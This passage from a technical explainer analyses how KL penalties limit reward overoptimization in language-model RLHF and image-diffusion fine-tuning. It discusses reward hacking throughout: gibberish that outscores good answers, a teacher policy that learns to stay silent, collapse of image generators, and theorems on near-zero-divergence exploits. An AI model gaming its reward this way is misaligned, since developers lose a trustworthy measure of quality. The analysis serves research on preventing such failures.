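In general, the penalty keeps a rarer, higher-reward answer less likely than the other only while its rarity in log units exceeds its reward advantage divided by β. Here the rarity is 20.6, and the reward advantage divided by β is 9.75 at β = 4, 19.5 at β = 2 and 39 at β = 1, so the two answers are equally likely at a β of about 1.9.

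The rule also applies to groups of outputs, and a group is less rare than any of its members. If there were a hundred different gibberish answers, each as rare and as highly rewarded as this one, gibberish would make up 96 percent of responses at β = 2 instead of 20 percent.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the formula as protection against collapse, because the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. This protection can be very weak. At β = 1, the policy still gives all three answers, but it gives the two sensible ones only about twice in a hundred million responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for the same effect in reasoning training, where one strategy takes over almost completely once its reward advantage divided by β is large enough.

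### A rough estimate for a long gibberish answer

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish was up to 2,048 tokens long and scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. They did not report how probable this text would be under an ordinary reference policy, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. Their best 133-token sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, or roughly −10 per token. At that rate, 2,000 tokens of gibberish have a log-probability of −20,000. Sensible answers together have nearly all of the reference policy's probability, so the gibberish's log-probability is about 20,000 lower than theirs combined. A reward advantage of 26 would outweigh this gap only if the KL coefficient β were below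 0.0013.

A long answer incurs such a large penalty because the log-probabilities of its tokens add up. However, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish repeats many of its fragments, and repeated text is much easier for language models to predict. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a language model the same sentence over and over. After a single repetition, more than 90 percent of its tokens became more probable, even when the "sentence" was a string of random tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that the probabilities quickly approached 1 for an ordinary sentence about a cemetery.

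Suppose the gibberish is a block of 100 tokens repeated twenty times. The first block has a rarity of 10 per token, or 1,000 in total. If the model gives each later token a probability of 0.9, the other 1,900 tokens add only about 200. The total rarity is then about 1,200 instead of 20,000, and the gibberish takes over once β falls below about 0.02.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Zhang and colleagues' text was not an exact loop, and Xu and colleagues found that random strings benefit less from repetition than ordinary sentences do. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) also reports that language models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text. On the other hand, there may be an enormous number of high-scoring gibberish answers, and as a group they would be less rare than this estimate for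 a single answer.

### A distribution instead of a single best input

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also includes a formula that isolates what the KL penalty adds to an ordinary prior. With it, the training objective becomes

average of [r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β × entropy of π

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and it is zero if the policy always gives the same response. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always give the response with the highest value in brackets, just as an image search with a log-prior returns its single best image.

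At β = 2, the values in brackets for the ordinary, good and gibberish answers are 0.8, −1.6 and −1.4, so a search for the single best answer would always return the ordinary one. The policy gives gibberish a fifth of the time, which makes the KL penalty the weaker safeguard in this case. If β drops to 1.8, the search always returns gibberish and the policy gives it 68 percent of the time.

The entropy term helps preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues argue that training on the reward alone would make a policy produce only its highest-scoring text, which would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. But the term's effect is limited because, as Lambert explains, the divergence penalizes a policy only for the responses it gives, not directly for those it drops. A policy could drop 99 percent of the reference policy's responses, by probability, with a divergence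 of only log 100, or about 4.6. In preserving variety, the KL penalty is most like the image methods that add noise at each step.

### Likely text is often not good text

The two kinds of search also behave differently when the prior is very strong. As β grows, the best policy approaches the reference policy, which produces normal text, whereas a search for a single text approaches the most probable text as λ grows, and that text is often useless.

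Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to each of 1,000 prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of the prompts. For two versions of the model trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16 and 7.7 percent.

This can happen even with a perfectly trained model. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. Because the good abstracts split their probability so many ways, each bad text is more probable than any single good abstract. A model that samples its responses would still produce a bad text only once in a trillion attempts.

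Human ratings in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) also show that the best responses were not the most probable. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), Meister, Wiher and colleagues propose that good text is about as surprising as natural language usually is, so text can be too predictable as well as too surprising. They present their evidence as preliminary.

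For text, a KL penalty is better than a search that adds a log-probability to the score, because a policy with a high β writes like the reference policy instead of giving the reference policy's most probable response. But the analogy with a prior for natural-looking images is weaker than the formula makes it look, because log π_ref(y) rewards predictability, and a bland or repetitive answer can be very predictable.

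### An average penalty instead of a limit on each output

Some image priors are strict limits, such as the rule that fixes the strength of every wave in an image. The KL penalty is an average, so a strange output that a policy produces only rarely costs it little. If the reference policy gives an output a probability of q, producing it a small fraction α of the time adds about

α × log(α/q)

to the divergence, provided that α is much larger than q. Kwa and colleagues applied this to their 133-token sequence. Producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 to the divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward, so the KL penalty would easily prevent it. The gibberish in the three-answer example is a much better bargain. Producing it 1 percent of the time adds 0.16 to the divergence and 0.39 to the average reward, which is worthwhile at β = 2 but not at β = 4.

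The average can also hide what a policy is doing. At β = 2, the best policy in that example has a divergence of 3.7, but you can't tell from that number that one in five responses is gibberish. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare, a policy can even achieve a very high average reward with a divergence close to zero. An absolute limit, such as a ban on responses that the reference policy gives less than once in a million attempts, would exclude the gibberish at any β. But it would also exclude nearly all good long answers, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable.

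### Natural data and a model's own habits

An image prior is supposed to favour images that look like photographs. The reference policy favours text that a language model tends to write, which differs from what people tend to write. Consecutive repeated sentences make up about 0.02 percent of the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues examined. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a language model the beginnings of 16,000 sentences written by people and had it always choose the most probable next token. It fell into loops 82 percent of the time. This looping has some basis in real text, since *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, the more likely it is to appear again.

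*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to a model of people without staying close to people. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but a model trained to imitate them does it one time in a thousand. A policy identical to the model then has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from people.

They also tested this by training a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as the student. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the researchers capped the total divergence from it over each conversation at 10 or 20. With a cap of 20, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, a safe result for the policy.

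Silence is improbable at the start of a conversation, so the policy used most of its KL budget there, as happens with repeated gibberish. After a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, and staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. Making the conversation longer therefore did not make silence less frequent.

The policy with a cap of 10 was often silent too. A divergence of 10 is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference policy does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, so the policy had probably diverged more from human behavior than from Mixtral's. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the policy with a cap of 20 in 89 percent of cases.

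This weakens the analogy with simple image priors, such as average wave strengths measured from photographs, more than the analogy with learned image priors, which have their own biases. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a learned prior may favour one network or dataset over others. A reference policy and a reward model may also share biases, because developers often build both from similar language models. If both favour the same odd text, the prior offers little protection where the score is wrong.

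## What happens when an image generator is trained to please a reward model?

An image generator trained only to raise a reward model's score loses variety, stops following the prompt and can end up producing abstract textures. A KL penalty prevents much of this, but how well it works depends on the generator, the training method and which stage of image generation it restrains most. The reward model is itself a vision network, so people can look at the images it scores highly, as they can with a classifier.

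### Reward models for images

Four learned scores recur in this research. The LAION aesthetic score rates how attractive an image is and ignores the prompt. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (the second Human Preference Score) were trained on people's preferences and score an image together with its prompt. The aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageReward builds on a similar network called BLIP.

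These models are about as accurate as the language reward models described earlier. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) report in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that most correctly predict no more than 65 to 70 percent of human choices held back from training. They wonder whether such choices contain a clear signal about how well an image matches its prompt.

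### Two ways to train the generator

Most of the experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image diffusion model, with 25 to 50 denoising steps per image. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model generate images, scores the finished ones, and makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more probable. DDPO needs only the score, so the reward can be anything a computer can calculate, such as the size of the image file.

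DRaFT instead passes the reward's gradient back through the generator:

change in weights ∝ (gradient of reward with respect to pixels) × (gradient of pixels with respect to weights)

Activation maximization would use the first factor to change an image's pixels directly. DRaFT is therefore activation maximization over the generator's weights. DGN-AM, the earlier search through an image generator, left its generator frozen, whereas DRaFT changes the network that was keeping the images natural. A common version, DRaFT-1, passes the gradient through only the last denoising step.

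### What over-trained generators draw

Jena and colleagues used DRaFT to train SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on PickScore. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the original model varied the pose and the background, but the trained model produced nearly the same picture each time. Training also made images more cartoonish, even when the prompt was for a photo. The trained model's images matched their prompts less well than the original model's, as measured by CLIP, even though PickScore also takes the prompt as input.

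Longer training has stronger effects. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show images from four successive stages of DRaFT-1 training on the aesthetic score. As the score rises, the subjects dissolve into abstract textures, which they call semantic collapse. The backgrounds and textures also become more alike across images, which they call diversity collapse.

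Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, found texture-like noise in images generated after 500 training steps, for prompts such as a painting of a pig. Their version of DRaFT may collapse more easily than the original because it trains all of the generator's weights, while the original trains only a small set of added ones (a technique called LoRA). But Kang and colleagues used LoRA, and their images still turned into textures.

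Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, measured the earlier part of this decline. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 simple animal prompts and checked the results with ImageReward. They measured variety as the average perceptual difference between pairs of images.

| Generator | Aesthetic score | Variety | ImageReward |
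|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV, their own method | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

The DDPO and DRaFT figures come from the last version of each model saved before the team judged that over-optimization had begun, though the images from these versions already had repetitive backgrounds. The averages are rough because ImageReward scores varied a lot across the three runs of each method, with standard deviations of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT.

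### Why variety and content disappear

Jena and colleagues prove that an image generator trained only on the reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring images, as Korbak and colleagues point out for text. If one image scores 0.9 and another 0.8, a generator that produces both averages less than 0.9, so it scores higher by producing only the first. Jena and colleagues conclude that "reward hacking" comes from maximizing the average reward, not from faults in the reward model.

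The proof explains the loss of variety, but not why the highest-scoring image is bad. For the aesthetic score, the reason is that it ignores the prompt, so the same image is best for every prompt and nothing in the reward favours keeping the pig. PickScore takes the prompt into account, so if training on it makes images match their prompts less well, the score must be partly wrong.

The proof also explains why one proposed remedy failed. The DRaFT paper reports that the generator still collapsed when more than 95 percent of the reward model's parameters were randomly switched off during training. The average over all these random versions is another fixed score, with its own highest-scoring image.

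Training a generator to improve a score can also make its pictures worse even when the score is computed exactly. When Dai and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, the images became blurred and less varied. File size is a fixed calculation with no learned errors to exploit, but it is a poor measure of what people want from a picture.

### Why the penalty applies to each denoising step

For text, developers can estimate the KL divergence from token probabilities. This is harder for images because a diffusion model can reach the same image from different starting noise and through different intermediate images. The probability of an image is a sum over all these paths, which no one can compute exactly.

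Each single step is simple, however. The generator draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction. If the trained and original models use the same spread σ, the divergence for one step is

(distance between the two centres)² / (2σ²)

If the centres differ by 0.1 in one coordinate and σ is 0.5, the penalty for the step is 0.02, and fifty such steps add up to a penalty of 1. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) explains that developers therefore penalize the sum over steps instead of the divergence between final images.

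The sum is an upper bound on the divergence they actually want to limit:

KL of whole paths = KL of final images + average KL of the paths leading to each image

The last term cannot be negative, so limiting the sum also limits how far the distribution of final images can move from the original model's. But the sum can be positive even when the final images haven't changed. Suppose the original model always produces the same image, by either of two paths with equal probability, and the trained model always takes the first path. The divergence between the paths is then log 2, or about 0.69, even though the images are identical and their divergence is zero.

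*Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain et al., 2024) avoids this bound with a method called relative trajectory balance. The method trains the generator until the new probability of every path is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward of the image at the end of the path. Summing over all the paths to an image then gives that image its probability under the optimum described in the previous section.

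The first test used a toy generator that produced points in 25 clusters, with a reward that ruled out all but nine. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty collapsed onto too few clusters. With a tuned penalty, it was still inaccurate, while the new method came close to the correct distribution.

### Results with and without the penalty

Venkatraman and colleagues also trained an image generator to please a classifier, which is very close to the image searches described earlier. The generator had learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, and the reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability for a chosen category. The team used FID to compare the results with real pictures of that category. (These FID values are on a different scale from the ones given earlier, but lower is still better.)

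| Training | Classifier's probability (geometric mean) | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 99.97% | 1.77 | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 9% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Relative trajectory balance | 12% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Without the penalty, the classifier was almost certain about the images, but as a set they looked much less like real ones. The penalty cut FID by 70 percent. It also greatly reduced the classifier's average confidence, but that average is a geometric mean, which a few very low probabilities can lower a lot, and the results varied widely between categories. Relative trajectory balance did better than the ordinary penalty, but the difference was small compared with the variation between categories.

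The KL penalty made little difference to the training score in experiments by Dai and colleagues. Their method, VARD, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished image and uses that prediction to guide every denoising step. After training on HPSv2, the generator averaged 0.3589 on new prompts with the penalty and 0.3575 without it, compared with 0.2695 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 before training. Because HPSv2 was also the training reward, overoptimization cannot be detected from these scores.

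A second test was better suited to that. The team trained generators on the aesthetic score, PickScore or ImageReward and judged them with HPSv2. Methods without a KL penalty often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially after training on the aesthetic score. VARD with the penalty had the highest HPSv2 scores throughout. The team also measured FID against the original generator's images, so a low value shows only that the generator had changed little.

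### A strength that suited one generator and broke another

Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50 on SDXL and the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two models share the same basic design, but SDXL produced high-quality images at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

In theory, a stronger penalty (a higher β) should only bring a generator closer to its original behaviour. The formula for the best policy therefore cannot explain this breakdown, which must have come from training itself. Developers cannot assume that raising β is always the cautious choice.

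Finding a good strength for the KL penalty also takes a lot of compute. Each run took 32 GPU-hours, so testing all eight strengths for one generator and one reward model took 256. A method that needs less compute is to train without a penalty and then shrink the changes to the weights by some factor, which a user can adjust without retraining. At a given reward, this tended to preserve variety better than a KL penalty for generators trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better for those trained on HPSv2.

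### Keeping the early steps close to the original

The usual penalty treats all denoising steps alike. Jena and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for images, because the early steps determine what kind of picture emerges and the later ones add detail. Their method, annealed importance guidance, starts each image with the original generator and gradually shifts to the trained one. The original generator provides variety, and the trained one can then change the style.

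Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, has a similar effect. At each step, SQDF predicts the finished image, scores it with the reward model and uses the gradient of that score, along with a KL penalty. The reward's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each step before the last, while the penalty keeps its full weight. At the first of 50 steps, the reward has about 0.6 percent of the weight it has at the last, which is like making β about 175 times as large at the start.

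The two teams give nearly opposite reasons for this. Jena and colleagues want to protect the early steps because those steps decide so much. Kang and colleagues discount them because they think each step has little influence on the final image, and because the final image is hard to predict from so much noise. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but variety and agreement with the prompt fell sharply, which fits either explanation.

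Starting with the original generator has a drawback. Jena and colleagues assume that a high-reward image lies near each kind of picture the generator can already produce. That is plausible for a change of style, but less so if the generator draws the wrong number of objects. Their method improved image quality a lot but barely improved agreement with the prompt.

### When the reference moves

Some recent methods measure the KL divergence from a copy of the generator that they update during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that this can let the generator drift far from its starting point. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies an image's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant factor. Ten rounds multiply it by exp(10r/β), the same as a single round with β one-tenth as large.

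Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that ties the generator to the original model. They adjust its strength according to the reward, so the generator can learn quickly at first but has less freedom to exploit the reward model later. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with rewards for drawing the right objects and for legible text. They report less reward hacking, as measured by preference scores not used in training.

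DAV, Lee and colleagues' method, also starts each round from the current generator. It searches for varied, high-scoring images and then trains the generator to make all of them more probable. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this directly trains the generator to cover every kind of image the search finds.

After 100 rounds without a penalty for diverging from the original model, DAV had the highest aesthetic score in the table above, and its ImageReward was slightly higher than before training. A model can therefore avoid semantic collapse without a fixed KL penalty. Adding one reduced the gain in aesthetic score by 40 percent, but raised ImageReward further and restored some of the lost variety.

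### Who judges the images

Most of these studies measure true quality with another learned model. Kang and colleagues used ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, and Lee and colleagues used ImageReward and CLIP. A low score from a second model is good evidence that something has gone wrong, since the generator was not trained to lower it. A high score is weaker evidence of success, because several of these models build on CLIP and the second model may therefore share the reward model's errors.

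An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much the choice of scoring model matters. They treated the aesthetic score as true quality, limited the number of queries to it, and trained generators against a second network that had learned to predict it. Both methods in the table used a KL penalty.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, an earlier method | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
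| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

The two methods did almost equally well on the aesthetic score alone, but ImageReward scores showed that SEIKO's images no longer matched their prompts. A KL penalty was not enough to prevent this, and the score used to represent true quality did not reflect it. Differences in penalty strength might explain part of the gap, but SQDF still gave the better trade-off on most measures when Kang and colleagues varied the strength for SQDF and for KL-penalized versions of DDPO and DRaFT.

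Jena and colleagues asked 36 participants to compare sets of nine images and collected more than 1,500 votes. Participants preferred annealed importance guidance to unrestrained DRaFT for both variety and quality. The study did not include generators trained with a KL penalty, so it does not show how people would rate those.

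## How reliably does a KL penalty keep language models in meaningful territory?

In most experiments, a strong enough KL penalty keeps a language model writing sensible text. But developers can't tell from the learned score when to stop training. In the worst theoretical case, a policy can reach arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero.

### Early evidence from summaries

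The first clear measurements date from 2020 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies to summarize Reddit posts, each with a KL penalty of a different strength, and labelers compared the results with summaries written by people. Training with a strong penalty improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less, until the predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

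The team published samples from a policy with a divergence of about 250. Most follow one template: someone "stubbornly" does something, followed by a row of question marks, the words "negatively effecting", and a plea such as "pls halp". A reader can still tell roughly what each post was about. The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so the divergence was at least 5 per token, and a typical token was about 180 times as probable under this policy as under the reference policy. This policy also had a KL penalty, but it was far too weak to prevent the divergence.

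### A larger reward model as the judge

Human judgments are too expensive for mapping the whole decline, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against one of the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

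They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The usual formula for how far this moves the policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all the responses the reference policy might give are ranked by score, with v running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n responses has density n × v^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning responses gives the formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 has a divergence of 5.9, and the best of 60,000 only 10.0. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing among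 1,000 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

The gold score first rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first and b how soon it turns down. The team settled on the best-of-n curve with data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Under this curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the reinforcement learning curve, the whole gain has gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

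Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A divergence of 10 may therefore be safe with one method and harmful with another.

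### What the penalty did to the curve

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, at any given divergence the policy reached a higher learned score, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much like stopping the run early.

The higher learned score is expected because the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest learned score possible for its divergence. In this experiment, the extra score was apparently all error. A developer who stops training at the right point gets the same benefit as one who uses the penalty, and both need some measure of true quality to find that point.

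Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained. The gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the small ones. If it shares some of their errors, the real decline could begin earlier than these curves suggest.

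### How much divergence the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, revised this picture by asking how the safe amount of divergence depends on the number of comparisons. They model the true quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, and the divergence is at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

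σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The first limit comes from the divergence. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and the policy can reach it only if K is at least 6.4. Divergence beyond that point does not help and may do harm. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons would raise the limit to only 5.2 standard deviations.

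To test the formula, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As they raised M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so only the slow growth is well established in that case. The team got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied to a fixed set of responses.

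That set had 8,192 responses per prompt, all from the reference policy, and no policy was being trained. Gibberish that the reference policy writes one time in a billion would almost certainly not appear in it. The experiment therefore measures how reward models fail on fairly normal text, and provides little evidence about the peaks that a long search can reach. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods like direct preference optimization.

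### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues examined the worst case. They write the learned score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large scores become rare. The chance of a score above t falls at least exponentially as t grows if the distribution is light-tailed, like a bell curve, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

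If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, the following construction gives a policy with an enormous average score and almost no divergence:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that the reference policy's response scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses from q to c/t, where c is the gain you want in the average score. Multiply them all by the same factor, and scale every other response down slightly to make room.
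3. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the responses now score above t.
4. The divergence is about (c/t) × log((c/t)/q).
5. Move t higher and repeat. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose c is 10. The table compares a heavy tail, where q is 1/t³, with a light one, where q is e^(−t).

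| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, then for any penalty strength β, there are policies whose gain in reward exceeds their KL penalty by as much as you like. The formula for the best policy also fails, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

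Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a near-zero divergence leaves average quality at best about where it started. The policy writes like the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an absurdly high score. Users would hardly notice these rare responses, but they wouldn't benefit from the training either. The construction proves only that such policies exist. Training might find a different high-scoring policy, with a large divergence and either better or worse answers.

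### Errors with light tails

The contrasting theorem assumes that true quality V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and that V has no upper limit. Under these conditions, weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the best policy's average true quality without limit. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), where U is the learned reward, and this factor equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy therefore favours good answers exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward model. It also favours overrated answers, but this doesn't lower average true quality.

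Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed in their experiments. They had already noted that if the learned score were true quality plus independent bell-curve noise of equal variance, half of every increase in score would be real improvement, and the gold score would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true for the lengths people compared but not for much longer ones.

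Kwa and colleagues suspect that the assumption that fails is independence between error and quality. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad answers, but has a standard deviation of 2 for those with quality between −1 and 1. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are then ordinary ones with a large error, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. This happens because an error of 10 is much more common than a quality of 10.

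To see which kind of tail real reward models have, the team tested two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The team's search for high-scoring strings, mentioned earlier, reached only 2.24 on Starling, while Llama's texts averaged 0.33.

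This is reassuring about text that a language model commonly writes. But a sample of 16,000 is too small to show how responses that occur once in a billion times would score, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher scores. The later search that found gibberish scoring far above GPT-5's answers used reinforcement learning and a different reward model. Gibberish can also take over when the scores have no heavy tail, as the earlier example with a low β showed.

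### What an imitator cannot rule out

A small divergence from the reference policy is little assurance of good behaviour if the reference policy itself permits bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues, who ran the silent-teacher experiment described earlier, also proved a theorem about this problem. Their reference policy is an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might have produced the human behaviour seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight.

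For any program that imitates people well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit all past behaviour equally well, so existing data can't distinguish them. The second is slightly longer, and each extra bit halves its weight, so if it needs 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the first program's weight. Once the event occurs, a policy can therefore switch to pure reward-seeking for a total KL divergence of at most 20 × log 2, or about 14, however long it continues.

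More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. Even if people never behave like the second program, the imitator still assigns that behavior some probability in a new situation, and training for reward can exploit this.

No real language model is such an imitator, and the argument also assumes that strategies for getting nearly maximal reward are simple to describe. The silent-teacher experiment did not test that assumption, but it did show the same one-off increase in divergence when the policy switched to a simple pattern. The team capped the total divergence in that experiment because the ordinary penalty worked poorly. At one strength, the penalty stopped restraining the policy as soon as the policy found a good enough strategy, and at a higher strength the policy never learned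 anything.

They propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. If the set includes an accurate model, anything the person would never do gets a probability of zero, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can do it. Where the models' probabilities differ, the lowest ones can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so the idea has not been tested experimentally.

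### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Because a KL penalty depends on a logarithm, making a response a million times more probable costs only 13.8 per use. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is too lenient and propose adding a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the ratio itself:

chi-squared penalty = β × average of π(y)/π_ref(y)

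Like the KL penalty, this penalty is averaged over the trained policy's own responses. A response that has become a million times more probable is penalized by a million times β. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With both penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β.

The difference is very large in the earlier example, where an ordinary answer scored 1, a good answer 3 and one-in-a-billion gibberish 40. At β = 2, the KL penalty alone lets the gibberish reach 20 percent of responses. With both penalties, it reaches one response in 57 million, about 18 times its original probability. β would have to fall to around one ten-millionth to make gibberish common. The good answer also gains less, rising from 10 percent to 15 instead of 18.5. If the best answers were very rare, the new penalty would limit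 them as much as it limits the gibberish.

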